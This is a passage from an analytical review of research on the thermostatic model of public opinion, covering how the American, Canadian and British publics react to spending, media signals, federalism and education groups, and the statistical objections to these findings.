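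Some of the 3.07-point party effect could be a reaction to real policy that the equation does not measure, because presidents also sign regulations and issue orders that never appear in appropriations. The estimate also rests on only six changes of party in the White House between 1976 and 2019. Provided GDP is an adequate stand-in, the study does rule out party labels as the whole explanation for the reaction to social spending. It does not show whether people learned about the spending from news reports, their own experience or politicians' complaints.

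### Mood under Biden, trade under Trump

Recent American opinion fits neither explanation well. Federal spending rose sharply during the pandemic under Joe Biden, a Democrat. Either the spending or his party should have moved mood to the right. But Tesler (2025) points out in *Americans are in an unusually liberal fiscal policy mood* that mood stayed close to its most liberal level on record and became slightly more liberal between 2020 and 2024. In the 2024 American National Election Study, support for expanding government services was the strongest since the survey first asked about it in 1982.

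Opinion on immigration did move right under Biden. Tesler attributes this to Republicans attacking Biden mainly over immigration and other cultural issues while leaving his more popular economic programs alone. If he is right, neither a bigger budget nor the party in power is enough to set off a reaction, and the reaction also depends on which policies the opposition attacks. Another possibility is that the pandemic raised the level of government services people wanted, so a thermostatic response could have occurred without showing up in overall opinion.

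Stimson's published series, last updated in July 2025, ends in 2024, so it does not cover Trump's second term. Responses to 2025 polls on individual programs look liberal. In one poll, 78% of adults wanted Congress to extend expiring health insurance subsidies, and in another, about three quarters opposed cuts to Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. But a single poll on each question does not show whether opinion moved after Trump returned to office.

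In early February 2025, 81% of Americans told Gallup that foreign trade was an opportunity for economic growth, up from about 60% in 2024, according to Good Authority's *On trade, public opinion is already moving away from Trump* (2025). Support for trade had also risen during Trump's first term. Mood would not have captured this change even if it had an estimate for 2025, because it excludes trade protection and immigration restriction, as Stimson noted with his 2018 figures.

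The timing suggests people were not reacting to the effects of tariffs. Trump had only just announced tariffs on Mexico, Canada and China, and had already paused those on Mexico and Canada. In separate polling by the Polarization Research Lab, liberals' views shifted most, and the shift began before he took office. They may have been reacting to Trump himself, or to expected policy, since he had promised tariffs during the campaign. Republicans also became more favorable, perhaps because they expected trade to go better under Trump. The 21-point rise may include both people who opposed his trade policy and people who trusted it.

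### When both parties move the same way

As long as parties do what people expect of them, it matters little in practice whether the public reacts to policy or to party labels. The difference appears when both parties change policy in the same direction.

Suppose a program stands at 40 on some scale and grows by 10 in every presidential term, whichever party is in power. After four terms that alternate between the parties, starting with the Democrats, it stands at 80. If the public reacted to policy, it would ask for less and less of the program. But a public that judged policy by the president's party would assume that the program had grown under the Democrats and shrunk under the Republicans, and would believe after four terms that it was back at 40. During the Republican terms, people would ask for more of the program even though it was already growing, and a politician who listened to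 them would make it grow faster.

Trump introduced tariffs on Chinese goods in his first term, and Biden kept most of them. Anyone who judged trade policy only by the president's party would have wrongly assumed in 2021 that it had been reversed.

The American public seems to fall between these two extremes. Based on Van Hauwaert and colleagues' estimates, a large increase in total social spending would lower support for more spending even if both parties had voted for it. If cuts in one field cancelled out an increase in another, the public might not react, because total spending would not change. Nobody has yet run a comparable test for rules and regulations with policy and party in the same equation.

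## Could the pattern be a statistical artefact?

Most of the estimates so far rest on a few decades of yearly figures and on equations in which researchers had to use a proxy for one of the terms. These limitations could make the public appear thermostatic when it is not, or hide a real thermostatic response.

### What a missing number can do

Nobody observes the preferred level of policy, $P^*$. Suppose it is 10, 20 and 30 in three successive years, while actual policy, $P$, is 8, 18 and 28. Demand for more policy, $R = P^* - P$, is then 2 every year. A researcher who has data only on $P$ and $R$ would see policy more than triple while demand stays flat. She would conclude that the public does not react, even though each extra unit of policy lowers $R$ by one for any given $P^*$.

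More generally, if $P^*$ rises by $b$ units on average for each unit that policy rises, the slope of a line relating $R$ to policy is

$$b - 1$$

When $b$ is 0, the slope is −1, which is the true effect. At 0.7 the slope is −0.3, and at 1 it is zero, as in the example. At 1.2 it is positive, so more policy seems to make people want even more. Politicians who follow public opinion more closely push $b$ closer to 1, which makes the public's reaction harder to detect.

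Even a perfect measure of $P^*$ would not help in the three-year example, because the preferred level is always exactly 2 above policy, so no method can separate the effects of the two. If we add a fourth year in which policy rises to 33 and the preferred level stays at 30, $R$ drops to −3. A researcher who includes $P^*$ in the equation then finds the true effect of −1, though this result depends entirely on the fourth year. If she leaves $P^*$ out, she gets −0.15.

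Van Hauwaert and colleagues were close to this situation because GDP, their stand-in, grew almost in parallel with social spending. Their result therefore depends heavily on the few years in which the two series diverged.

A bad stand-in can also make the public seem to react against policy when it doesn't. Suppose the public ignores policy, so the demand it reports is $P^*$. A researcher uses dislike of a foreign enemy as her stand-in for $P^*$, but presidents who want a bigger army also talk up the enemy, so the stand-in equals $P^* + 0.5P$. Reported demand then equals the stand-in minus $0.5P$, and the equation gives policy an effect of −0.5 when its true effect is zero. Dislike of the Soviet Union could have had this flaw as a stand-in in the 1980s.

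Wlezien can answer that his results do not depend on the stand-ins. The negative correlation between defense appropriations and net support appears without them, and a correlation that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time if the two were unrelated. For total social appropriations, leaving out economic expectations changes the coefficient from −0.18 to −0.15, and the effect remains when he drops any single year. He also points out that politicians' responses to the public cannot explain a negative result. If Congress votes for more money because people ask for it, demand and appropriations rise together, which makes a thermostatic response harder to detect.

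This answer is good but incomplete, because the preferred level may have fallen for unrelated reasons in years when budgets grew. In a simple correlation, that would look like a reaction to the budget.

### Series that drift

Government spending in one year is usually last year's spending plus some change, with no tendency to return to a fixed average. Econometricians call a series integrated if past changes stay in it permanently, and stationary if it keeps returning to a stable average. Two integrated series with no connection often look closely related because both have drifted.

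Political scientists often deal with this by using an error-correction model. For opinion and policy it has the form

$$\Delta R_t = a + \alpha R_{t-1} + \beta_0 \Delta P_t + \beta_1 P_{t-1} + e_t$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the immediate effect of a change in policy, and $\beta_1$ is the effect of last year's policy level. The coefficient $\alpha$ is normally negative and measures how fast opinion returns to its long-run path. The total effect of a permanent change in policy, called the long-run multiplier, is $-\beta_1/\alpha$. If $\beta_1$ is −0.2 and $\alpha$ is −0.5, a permanent one-unit increase in policy eventually lowers $R$ by 0.4.

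In 2016 Taylor Grant and Matthew Lebo argued that political scientists should use this model only in "rare instances". They were partly concerned with how researchers interpret $\alpha$. Suppose opinion has nothing to do with policy, but each year it keeps half its distance from its own average. The equation will still give an $\alpha$ of −0.5, and a careless reader could take this as proof that opinion corrects itself toward policy. If opinion is integrated, ordinary significance tests also make $\alpha$ look more reliable than it is.

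Another concern was equation balance. A series that stays within bounds cannot depend in the long run on one that keeps growing, unless something else in the equation offsets the growth. Net support must stay between −100 and +100, while social spending has grown for decades, so an equation that explains net support by spending alone is unbalanced. The thermostatic model offers a remedy, because $P^*$ and $P$ can both grow without limit while the difference between them stays small. Econometricians call two such series cointegrated. But this remedy requires a stand-in that follows $P^*$ over the long run, so the missing preferred level is still a problem.

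Grant and Lebo reanalyzed at least two published studies of public opinion. Nathan Kelly and Peter Enns had studied how economic inequality affects policy mood, and Casillas, Enns and Wohlfarth had studied whether public opinion influences the Supreme Court. Neither was mainly a test of whether the public reacts to spending. Enns, Kelly and colleagues (2016) reexamined both studies and concluded that the methods and findings were sound. They were defending their own work, but they also had a point about fractional integration, the alternative Grant and Lebo recommended. This technique allows a series to fall between stationary and integrated, and methodologists disagree about whether it is useful for short political series.

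Luke Keele, Suzanna Linn and Clayton Webb also defended the error-correction model. In the corrected text of their reply, *Erratum for Keele, Linn and Webb (2016)*, they stood by their advice to focus on the long-run multiplier and to match the statistical test to the theory. The dispute is hard to settle with political data, because tests for whether a series is integrated have little power with only a few dozen observations.

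Wlezien's 1995 results are less likely than many others to be a statistical artefact. He related changes in opinion to percentage changes in appropriations, which removes most of the drift. He also tried a method designed for cointegrated series and reported no meaningful difference, although 15 observations are too few to make that check very reassuring. Studies that relate the level of opinion to the level of spending are at greater risk. One warning sign is that the Canadian defense result disappeared when Soroka and Wlezien included a time trend.

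### When the pollsters called

In 1992, Hartley and Russett found no public reaction to defense policy, which is the main early result against the thermostatic model. Wlezien attributed this result to their use of yearly averages, and a hypothetical example shows how much such averages can distort findings.

Suppose net support for defense spending is +20 in three polls taken before the fall of 1980. Congress then votes for a large increase, and net support falls to +5 in a December poll and stays there through 1981. The average for 1980 is about +16. A researcher who compares that average with the increase Congress passed the same year sees high demand alongside a growing budget, as if politicians were following the public and the public weren't reacting. The drop appears in the 1981 average, but she will connect it with the budget only if she compares that average with the appropriations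 Congress passed in 1980. Averaging can therefore hide the public's response and, as Wlezien noted, exaggerate how closely policy follows opinion.

Wlezien had the same problem in his own data. The General Social Survey interviewed people between February and April, but it did not run in 1979 or 1981. The Roper polling organization asked the same questions in those years, but only in December, when people had already reacted to the next budget. For defense, he found Gallup polls from earlier in both years and used those. For social programs, he had only the Roper polls. He said this made a reaction slightly harder to find.

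His explanation is convincing because it specifically predicts that opinion should shift between polls taken just before a budget decision and those taken just after it. Matching a poll with the wrong budget is also more likely to obscure a real reaction than to create a false one.

### Does support for democracy fall when democracy grows?

Measurement error weakened a claim about support for democracy much more. *In the Mood for Democracy?* (Claassen 2020) tested whether people support democracy less when they get more of it. An older theory predicts the opposite, that people who live in a democracy learn to value it.

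Claassen collected results from 1,391 national surveys, which used 52 different questions and left long gaps in many countries. He used a statistical model to turn them into yearly estimates of support for democracy in each country, partly by assuming that opinion in any year equals the previous year's opinion plus a random change. He then compared these estimates with expert-based ratings of democracy in 135 countries for up to 30 years, using error-correction models and simpler models of yearly changes.

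When democracy rose by one standard deviation, support for it seemed to fall by 0.058 standard deviations in the same year (standard error 0.023). In a simulation based on Claassen's model, support fell by 0.084 standard deviations in total and took about ten years to recover. Stronger courts, legislatures and individual rights accounted for the decline, while freer elections had no reliable effect. Claassen's clearest example was Venezuela, where support for democracy rose as Hugo Chávez dismantled democratic institutions. But the pattern was weak even in Claassen's own results, where models of yearly changes explained less than 1% of the variation in support.

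Each yearly estimate had a margin of error, which was wide where surveys were rare. Claassen used only the central estimates in his equations, as if he had measured support perfectly. Tai, Hu and Solt (2024), in *Democracy, Public Support, and Measurement Uncertainty*, repeated the analysis without that assumption. They drew many plausible histories of opinion from the range that the surveys allowed, estimated the same equation on each one, and combined the results. They treated the ratings of democracy and corruption in the same way. The negative effect was no longer statistically significant, even when they increased the number of surveys to 1,889. Claassen's separate finding that public support helps democracy survive also lost significance.

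Tai and colleagues later corrected their data. They removed 19 surveys that overrepresented cities, changed how they treated people who gave no answer, and fixed an error in the survey weights. They reported the same conclusions after these corrections.

*Revisiting the evidence on thermostatic response to democratic change*, by the same three researchers (Hu, Tai and Solt), reports another weakness in Claassen's analysis. His model needed every answer to count either as support for democracy or as lack of support, but most of the questions offered more than two answers, so he had to choose which ones counted as support. On a question about honest elections, he counted "very important" but not "somewhat important", although on most other questions he counted every answer above the middle. He also treated people who gave no answer as unsupportive. He could instead have treated them as supportive,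 dropped them, or assumed that they opposed whatever regime they lived under.

Hu and colleagues ran Claassen's main model on all 16 combinations of four ways of drawing the line and four ways of treating missing answers. In their simulations, no combination produced a statistically significant decline in support, and 11 produced a significant increase within three decades, as the older theory predicts. Claassen's combination gave a larger initial drop than most of the others.

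Claassen (2023) responded in a correction to his article, where he acknowledged errors in the survey data, including a wrong sample size for a Canadian survey. According to Hu and colleagues, he denied that his departures from the usual coding rule were mistakes.

The critics have the better case. They have shown that evidence for the effect is missing, but a small, brief drop in support could still fall within the margins of error.

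This may also not have been a good test of the thermostatic model. Many of the surveys asked whether democracy is desirable or better than some alternative, which is closer to $P^*$ than to $R$. Someone can think her country now has enough checks on its government and still believe that democracy is the best system. The model predicts that she will want less additional democracy, but not that her opinion of democracy will fall.

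Policy mood has a similar weakness, because it is also estimated from many different questions. Net support is simpler, since it comes from one question that is always worded the same way, but it still contains sampling error. In a poll of 1,500 people where 45% say "too little" and 20% say "too much", net support has a standard error of about 2 points.

Polling error can look like a thermostatic response. Suppose true net support is always +20, but one poll finds +24. Politicians increase the budget in response, and the next poll finds +20 again. The public appears to have reacted against the increase, even though its opinion never changed. This could matter for social programs, where the estimated responses are only a point or two. It cannot explain the defense result, because Wlezien's estimate implies that a 10% increase in appropriations lowers net support by 27 points compared with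 no increase.

### Would individual people react?

National figures cannot show who changed their answers or why, but an experiment can. Researchers tell a random half of the respondents what the government spends, then ask everyone whether it should spend more. Random assignment makes the preferred level of spending, $P^*$, the same on average in both groups, so any difference in their answers must come from the information. The experiment therefore needs no proxy for the unmeasured $P^*$.

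In 2018 Philipp Lergetporer and colleagues published experiments of this kind from Germany and the United States. In both countries, people who were told how much the government already spent on education were less likely to support an increase. The effects varied with what people already knew, which suggests that they were responding to the facts, not just to hearing a large sum. However, the experiments changed beliefs about the level of spending, while the thermostatic model is about changes in spending over time. They show that people would react if they knew the figure, but they don't test whether people learn it on their own, which is the hardest part.

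A deeper objection is that people may not have preferences of their own, as the model requires. *The impact of public opinion on voting and policymaking* (Ahrens 2024) reviews research suggesting that most people hold broad values, such as equality or limited government, and take their views on specific policies partly from politicians. The political scientist John Zaller went further, arguing that people answer surveys from whatever considerations come to mind, and that politicians supply many of these through the media. On this view, there may be no stable $P^*$.

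Some of the evidence comes from panel surveys, which interview the same people repeatedly. When the Danish Liberals and the Danish People's Party suddenly changed their position on unemployment insurance, their supporters became more hostile to the insurance, but supporters of other parties did not. In an American experiment, legislators sent constituents letters stating randomly chosen positions. People moved toward their legislator's position even when the letter gave no real argument for it.

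These studies show that politicians can change what people want, so a fall in $R$ after a successful persuasion campaign could look like a reaction to policy.

Persuasion by the government cannot easily explain why opinion moves against it. When a governing party expands a program and its supporters follow, support for the program should rise. Overall support falls only if the rest of the public moves further the other way, perhaps because opposition politicians have persuaded them. That would be a real shift in opinion, and politicians who read the polls would feel pressure from it, but people would be reacting more to an argument about the policy than to the policy itself.

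Ahrens finds that people resist their party's cues when they know a subject well, or when the cues conflict with their values or interests. Ahrens calls public opinion an "elastic corridor" because it limits what parties can do, but parties can widen those limits. This seems to fit the evidence better than the idea that politicians simply manufacture opinion.

### What survives

These objections are weakest against the American reaction to defense spending. That reaction appears without the use of a proxy measure, comes from yearly changes rather than shared trends, and is much too large to be sampling error. Its exact size is less certain because the estimate comes from so few years.

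The reaction to total social spending is probably real but small. In the longest series, the finding depends on GDP being a good substitute for the preferred level of spending. I would not rely on the claim that more democracy makes people turn against it.

In Wlezien's data, Americans' support for education spending hardly responded to the education budget, yet in the experiments people wanted a smaller increase once they knew how much schools already received. It seems they were willing to react to the budget but didn't know how large it was.

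## How do people learn what policy is and who made it?

Most people know few facts about policy, and hardly anyone reads appropriations bills. Yet net support for defense spending fell when Congress increased the defense budget in the early 1980s, so enough people must have learned of the increase to change overall public opinion.

Poorly informed people may add up to a sensible public because their mistakes cancel out. Suppose the defense budget rises, ten people in a hundred know it, and the other ninety guess, splitting evenly. Then 55 people say the budget rose and 45 say it fell. If the budget falls the next year, the numbers reverse, because the guesses still cancel out and the ten informed people change their answer.

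Neuner, Soroka and Wlezien (2016) point out in *The Clues in the News* that this does not explain how the ten informed people in a hundred found out. The informed group must also be larger than that. When Enns and Kellstedt divided Americans by political sophistication, even the least sophisticated changed their opinions at about the same time and to about the same extent as everyone else.

People need only a rough idea of the direction and size of a change, though, which tests of political knowledge rarely ask about.

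### Counting sentences

Soroka and Wlezien (2022), in *Information and Democracy*, looked for this kind of information in American news about defense, welfare, health, education and the environment. Soroka described the method in the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), a think tank's podcast interview about the book. He and Wlezien collected coverage from 17 newspapers and six television stations, going back to 1980. A computer then searched for sentences that combined a word for the policy field, a word for money and a word for a rise or a fall. For each fiscal year they subtracted one count from the other:

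$$M_t = U_t - D_t$$

$U$ is the number of sentences about increases, $D$ is the number about cuts, and $M$ is the media signal. A year with 900 sentences about increases and 600 about cuts scores +300. The number of sentences also serves as a measure of the size of the change, assuming that a big increase gets more coverage than a small one.

The method is crude. In the word lists that Neuner and colleagues used for defense, "cost" counts as a spending word and "more" as a sign of an increase, so a sentence about a battle that cost more lives than expected would count as a spending increase. As a check, Soroka and Wlezien had people code sentences by hand and trained a program to imitate their coding. The program and the word lists both misclassified many sentences, but their yearly totals correlated above 0.8 in every field.

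That agreement shows that the two methods measure the same thing, but checking whether the coverage was accurate requires comparing it with budgets. Neuner and colleagues did this for defense, using 52,805 articles from the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* between 1980 and 2015. About 40% of the articles mentioned spending, and 35,207 sentences indicated an increase or decrease. The yearly signal in the coverage correlated at 0.68 with the change in appropriations and matched its direction in 26 of 32 fiscal years.

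In the other six years, newspaper coverage indicated an increase, but the budget fell after inflation. The mismatch disappears if the budget figures aren't adjusted for inflation, so the newspapers were probably reporting unadjusted dollar amounts. If the budget grows by 2% while prices rise by 4%, a story about higher spending is correct in dollars, even though the money buys about 2% less. Governments can cut a program this way without announcing a cut, and newspaper readers would have little reason to ask for more spending.

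According to the Niskanen Center interview, coverage of welfare and health also followed federal budgets, but coverage of education and the environment hardly did. Wlezien had earlier found that Americans respond specifically to what happens in defense, welfare and health, and he does not think it a coincidence that coverage provides a usable signal in the same three fields.

Coverage of education and the environment probably falls short for different reasons. States and local districts pay for most American schools, so a story about school budgets is often not about the federal government. Much environmental policy consists of rules, which a search for spending words would miss.

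In *Media Coverage Isn't as Bad as You Might Think*, a post about the book, Wlezien and Soroka (2022) accept that the news gives too much attention to violent crime and increasingly treats tweets as public opinion. But a newspaper can have these faults and still report correctly that Congress raised the defense budget.

### Can readers pick it up?

Neuner and colleagues also tested whether ordinary readers notice these sentences. They recruited about 1,350 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and asked them to read newspaper articles from a set of 37, without telling them at first what to look for. The readers' answers matched those of trained coders 57% of the time on whether spending was changing. Of those matching answers, 79% also matched on the direction of the change, so roughly 45% of all answers were right on both.

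That is well short of everyone, but far more than the ten in a hundred in the earlier example. Paid readers probably concentrate harder than someone skimming the news, but they did about as well on their first article as on their second, when they knew which questions were coming.

Readers had more trouble with articles that mentioned both increases and cuts. They also seemed to assume that spending goes up unless they read otherwise. Among readers who thought spending was changing, those whose articles gave no clear direction still leaned toward an increase, and mentions of cuts moved answers more than mentions of increases did. This error does not cancel out, because most people make it in the same direction.

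### Do people react to the budget or to the news?

If people learn about the budget from the news, an equation that predicts their perceptions of spending from both should show that the news has most of the effect. This can be tested with survey questions from the American National Election Studies, which between 1982 and 1992 asked people what the federal government was doing about defense spending and, separately, what it should do. Both answers used a scale from 1 (greatly decrease) to 7 (greatly increase).

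Neuner and colleagues analyzed 8,802 of these interviews. When the equation left out the media signal, each extra $1 billion in appropriations raised perceived spending by about 0.03 points. When the equation included the signal, the effect of appropriations disappeared, and the signal had a clear effect. The signal had no reliable effect on people who said they did not follow the news. Each additional point of perceived spending lowered the spending people wanted by 0.186 points.

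Past coverage mattered as well as the latest year's. The final equation includes both this year's signal and a running total of the signals so far, each with a coefficient of 0.001. If coverage scores +187 (one standard deviation) in a single year, each term raises perceived spending by 0.19 points, and preferences fall by about 0.07 points as a result. After five such years, the running total is 935, perceived spending is 1.12 points higher, and preferences are 0.21 points lower. These figures are rough because the published coefficients are heavily rounded, but they suggest that coverage moves opinion noticeably only after several years in the same direction.

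The evidence is limited because the 8,802 interviews come from only six surveys. The budget and the media signal therefore each take only six values, and the final equation includes three variables that vary only between surveys. Many explanations could fit six points. Preferences may also partly shape perceptions, since someone who wants a much bigger army may see any budget as neglect.

Soroka and Wlezien's *Information and Democracy* uses about four decades of data, and its publisher describes news coverage as "a critical mediating force" in the public's response to spending. In the Niskanen Center interview, Soroka said that coverage affects preferences even after controlling for the budget, the economy and the president's party. If the news only passed on the budget figures, it should have no effect of its own, so people also react to whatever else it contains, including mistakes and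 predictions. Some coverage is about next year's budget, so people may be reacting partly to changes that Congress has not yet made and may never make.

People can also learn about policy from how it affects them. After George W. Bush cut taxes in the early 2000s, the belief that taxes were too high declined most among those who gained most from the cuts, the wealthy and to a lesser extent the middle class. The news was available to everyone, so the difference suggests that some people learned about the cuts from their own tax bills. Wealthier people may also have followed the debate more closely.

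### Benefits paid through the tax code

Governments can help people buy houses by sending them money or by letting them deduct mortgage interest from their taxable income. The deduction, which economists call a tax expenditure, also costs the government money, but no agency sends a check. Ellis and Faricy (2022), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, put such tax breaks at nearly 40% of American social welfare spending.

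Sides (2013), in *How government spending moves public opinion*, summarizes a 2011 article by Ellis and Faricy, which found that public mood became more conservative when the government spent more on direct benefits such as Medicare and Social Security, but more liberal when it gave up more money through tax breaks. Both relationships were stronger among people with more education. If people simply failed to notice tax breaks, an increase in them would have left mood unchanged.

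They explain this by arguing that the public reacts to a policy's ideological direction as well as the amount of money involved. Direct benefits go mainly to people who are old, poor or out of work, and the government provides them itself. Tax breaks mostly help people who are better off. A $10,000 deduction saves $3,500 for someone who pays a 35% rate on that income and $1,000 for someone who pays 10%. Expanding tax breaks is therefore a conservative policy, and a thermostatic public should respond by moving left.

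This would require people to know a surprising amount about the tax code, and an experiment by the same two researchers suggests that many do not. Faricy and Ellis described identical social programs as either direct spending or tax breaks, and people generally preferred the tax-break version. When they told people which tax breaks favored the rich, support for those tax breaks fell. The information should have made little difference if people had already known who benefited. Republicans responded more to how the government delivered a benefit, while Democrats responded more to who gained from it.

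The experiment fits poorly with the idea that the public as a whole sees tax breaks as conservative policy. It fits better with another argument in *The Other Side of the Coin*, that people who know little about a program take a tax break as a sign that its recipients work and pay taxes, and so deserve help.

A strong economy could have produced both the larger tax breaks and the more liberal mood. The mortgage deduction costs more when house prices rise, even without a new law, and earlier research found that Americans become more liberal when they are optimistic about the economy. The conservative reaction to direct spending agrees with the other evidence on social programs, but the liberal reaction to tax breaks is much less certain.

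### Which government did it?

In a federation, people may know that spending went up without knowing which government raised it. Wlezien and Soroka contrast two ways of dividing responsibility. Under what Americans call dual federalism, each policy area belongs to one level of government, so the source of a change is clear. More often, national and regional governments both spend on the same area, or one gives the other money to spend. A citizen who then hears that welfare spending has risen still does not know whether to ask the national government for less.

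Canadian welfare policy is a good test of whether people know which government is responsible for a policy, because the federal and provincial governments both pay for welfare and the polling firm Environics asked specifically about federal spending. Wlezien and Soroka found that changes in federal and provincial spending affected demand for federal spending equally, which suggests that Canadians did not distinguish between the two.

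So if the provinces spend an extra $1 billion, demand for federal welfare spending falls even though the federal government has done nothing. If the federal government cuts $1 billion and the provinces replace it, demand doesn't change, and federal politicians face no public reaction to the cut.

Voters could respond this way without being confused, although Wlezien and Soroka regard it as confusion. Suppose a voter cares only about how much help poor people get. When her province provides more, she will want less from the federal government, even if she knows who paid for what. Her poll answers would look the same as those of someone who has mixed up the two governments. Either way, when federal politicians read a poll about their own spending, they are partly seeing a reaction to provincial decisions.

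Wlezien and Soroka cite research in which a plurality of Canadians could not say which government was responsible for several important fields. The American evidence is more encouraging. Arceneaux, in *Does Federalism Weaken Democratic Representation in the United States?*, concludes from survey data that citizens do form opinions about what each level of government does. Yet Schleicher, in *Federalism and State Democracy*, describes state and local elections in which people vote mostly on their view of the president and Congress. These findings can both be true because a person can know that the state runs the schools without knowing how it changed them last year.

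### Does federalism explain the differences between countries?

Soroka and Wlezien expected the public to respond most in unitary states, where the national government makes most of the decisions. Their comparison of three countries seems to support this. The public's response was best informed in Britain, which was a unitary state for most of the period, and least consistent in Canada. Both countries have parliamentary government and plurality elections, so neither feature can explain why they differ.

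The pattern within Canada does not fit the theory, however. Canadians respond most clearly on welfare, where responsibility is shared, and not reliably on defense, where the federal government alone is responsible. Perhaps Canadians pay little attention to defense. That could reconcile this pattern with the theory, but only if public interest matters more than the division of powers.

Some of the difference may come from the data. The Canadian question reminded people that more services could mean higher taxes, so their views on taxes may have affected their answers. Much federal money for health and education also reached the provinces in grants that covered several purposes, and Wlezien and Soroka could not tell how much went to each. If the measure of federal health spending is wrong, opinion will appear not to follow spending even when people know what the government is doing.

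In *Political Institutions and the Opinion–Policy Link*, Wlezien and Soroka (2012) combined four rounds of an international survey with government spending figures for 17 countries. They report that the thermostatic model holds beyond the original three countries and that political institutions affect how strongly opinion and policy respond to each other.

But four surveys in 17 countries give at most 68 observations. Federalism hardly changes within a country in that time, so testing its effect means comparing 17 countries that differ in many other ways. The study also uses total government spending, so it cannot compare policy areas run by one government with areas that several governments share. That comparison would be the most direct test of the theory, and in Canada the result is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

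### When fewer people follow the news

Soroka and Wlezien used newspapers and television because those were the only media that spanned the whole period they studied. Since then, many newsrooms have shrunk, and audiences have spread across cable channels, websites and social media.

The split of audiences among news channels may matter less than one would expect. In the Niskanen Center interview, Wlezien said that CNN, MSNBC and Fox gave strikingly similar signals about the direction of spending. Viewers of different channels can learn that a budget increased even if they hear opposite opinions about the increase.

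It is probably worse if people stop following political news altogether, which Soroka suggested some may do because they are tired of the arguments. Take the earlier example in which the public wants policy at 60 and it now stands at 40. Let $s$ be the share of each policy change that the public registers. The demand people report is then

$$20 - s(P - 40)$$

Politicians who follow this demand stop when it reaches zero, at $P = 40 + 20/s$. If people register all of a change in policy, policy stops at 60, the level they want. If they register 80% of it, policy stops at 65, and if they register half, at 80. In each case the public reacts against policy and a researcher would find a negative coefficient, but policy can end up far from what people want. People might learn the rest later, from higher taxes for example, and policy would then have to come back down.

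The loss of reporters probably reduces public knowledge of small and local policies first. Dozens of outlets report on the defense budget, so people could still learn whether it was rising or falling if several of them closed. Only one reporter may regularly cover a state agency, and when that reporter leaves, the public may hear nothing about the agency's budget. People can still look up the figures or ask an AI chatbot, but they won't think to do so unless they already suspect that something has changed.

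### What a policy change needs in order to be noticed

Soroka (2017) puts the general condition as "a sufficient amount of clear and accurate information about policy change". The evidence suggests some more specific ones:

- Journalists cover the field regularly, or people can see the change for themselves, as with a tax cut.
- Most of the coverage points in the same direction.
- The change appears in the figures that journalists report. A budget that loses value through inflation may not.
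- Coverage continues for several years, unless the change is very large.
- People recognize the change as something the government did, which is harder when a benefit arrives as a tax deduction.
- For the reaction to reach the right politicians, people also have to know which government made the change.

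## Do all groups react, and has polarization weakened the reaction?

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro found little sign that the thermostatic response comes mostly from people who follow politics, even though news about a budget reaches those people far more often. Their book *The Rational Public* (1992) examined fifty years of American survey answers. When opinion changed, it usually changed in the same direction among rich and poor, and among people with more and less schooling, even if those groups wanted different things. Political scientists call such groups parallel publics.

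Suppose half of a country rents and half owns a home. Net support for housing spending is +50 among renters and +10 among owners, so the national figure is +30. The government then raises the housing budget, and net support falls to +40 among renters and 0 among owners. Both groups and the national figure have fallen by 10 points, although the gap between the groups is still 40 points.

The national figure would also have fallen to +20 if renters had dropped to +30 while owners ignored the news, or if a tenth of the public had swung by 100 points and nobody else had moved. A politician who sees only the national figure can't tell these cases apart, but they have different implications for democracy. Soroka and Wlezien (2012), in *Disaggregating Public Responsiveness and Policy Representation*, point out that if only part of the public pays attention, policymakers may represent only that part.

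### People with little schooling

Philip Converse's research did much to show how little most people know about politics. He thought that uninformed people's survey answers were mostly noise that cancels out, leaving the opinions of a small, knowledgeable minority.

*Policy Mood and Political Sophistication* (Enns and Kellstedt 2008) tested this by building a version of policy mood from 31 General Social Survey questions for 1972 to 2004. It calculated mood separately for people without a high school diploma, people with one, and college graduates. If Converse was right, mood in the least educated group should have moved at random.

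All three education groups became more conservative in the late 1970s and more liberal in the 1980s. Mood among high school graduates and college graduates correlated at 0.92. The correlation between college graduates and people without a high school diploma was only 0.58, but each of those groups was about a fifth of the sample, so their yearly figures contain more sampling error. When Enns and Kellstedt instead sorted people into three groups of similar size by vocabulary test score, mood in the lowest and highest groups correlated at 0.71.

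Enns and Kellstedt tested whether a few well-informed people who had left school early could have produced all the movement in the least-educated group by looking at people with less and less schooling. Mood among those who had not completed seventh grade, about 3% of respondents, still correlated at 0.89 with mood among everyone without a diploma. The overlap between the two groups raises the correlation, but the smaller group makes up only a seventh of the larger one. The correlation dropped sharply, to 0.51, only for people who had not completed sixth grade. In a survey of 1,500 people, that group would have fewer than 30 members, too few for a reliable yearly figure.

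Groups can also move together for different reasons, so the researchers estimated how inflation and unemployment affected mood in each group. In their equation, a share $\lambda$ of last year's mood carries over into this year's. If the immediate effect of inflation is $\beta$, the total effect is $\beta/(1-\lambda)$, and a share $1-\lambda$ of that total arrives in the first year.

| | No high school diploma | High school diploma | College degree |
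|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect of one more point of inflation on mood | −0.43 | −0.45 | −0.79 |
| Share of mood carried over from last year | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Total effect | −2.05 | −1.88 | −1.98 |
| Share of the total effect in the first year | 21% | 24% | 40% |

Inflation eventually made all three groups more conservative by about the same amount, but college graduates seem to have shifted sooner. The evidence for this difference in speed is only suggestive, because the differences between the groups' coefficients were not statistically significant. Yearly data also could not show whether educated people moved first and others then followed them.

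This tests how people react to the economy, which is easier to notice than policy because anyone who buys groceries learns about inflation. More direct evidence comes from Soroka and Wlezien's work for *Information and Democracy*. In the Niskanen Center interview, Wlezien said that people with different levels of education, information and income respond to spending in similar ways.

Parallel movement in general mood can also hide disagreement on particular questions. Answers to a question about helping the poor moved with the group's overall mood among college graduates (a correlation of 0.69) but against it among people without a diploma (−0.68). Surveys asked that question in only 16 of the years, but the contrast is large.

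### Rich and poor, Democrats and Republicans

Soroka and Wlezien, in *On the Limits to Inequality in Representation* (2008), compared net support across income groups, education groups and parties in eight spending fields from 1973 to 2004. The table gives some of their averages. They used Cronbach's alpha to measure how closely three groups move together, but alpha can be high even when the groups are only weakly correlated. The last column therefore converts it into the approximate average correlation between pairs of groups, using $\alpha/(3-2\alpha)$.

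| Field | Average net support in each group | Approximate correlation between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare, by income | Low −8, middle −31, high −41 | 0.86 |
| Welfare, by party | Democrats −14, independents −28, Republicans −45 | 0.87 |
| Defense, by education | No diploma −6, high school −16, more than high school −36 | 0.90 |
| Defense, by party | Democrats −24, independents −23, Republicans −3 | 0.90 |
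| Health, by party | Democrats +68, independents +61, Republicans +45 | 0.73 |
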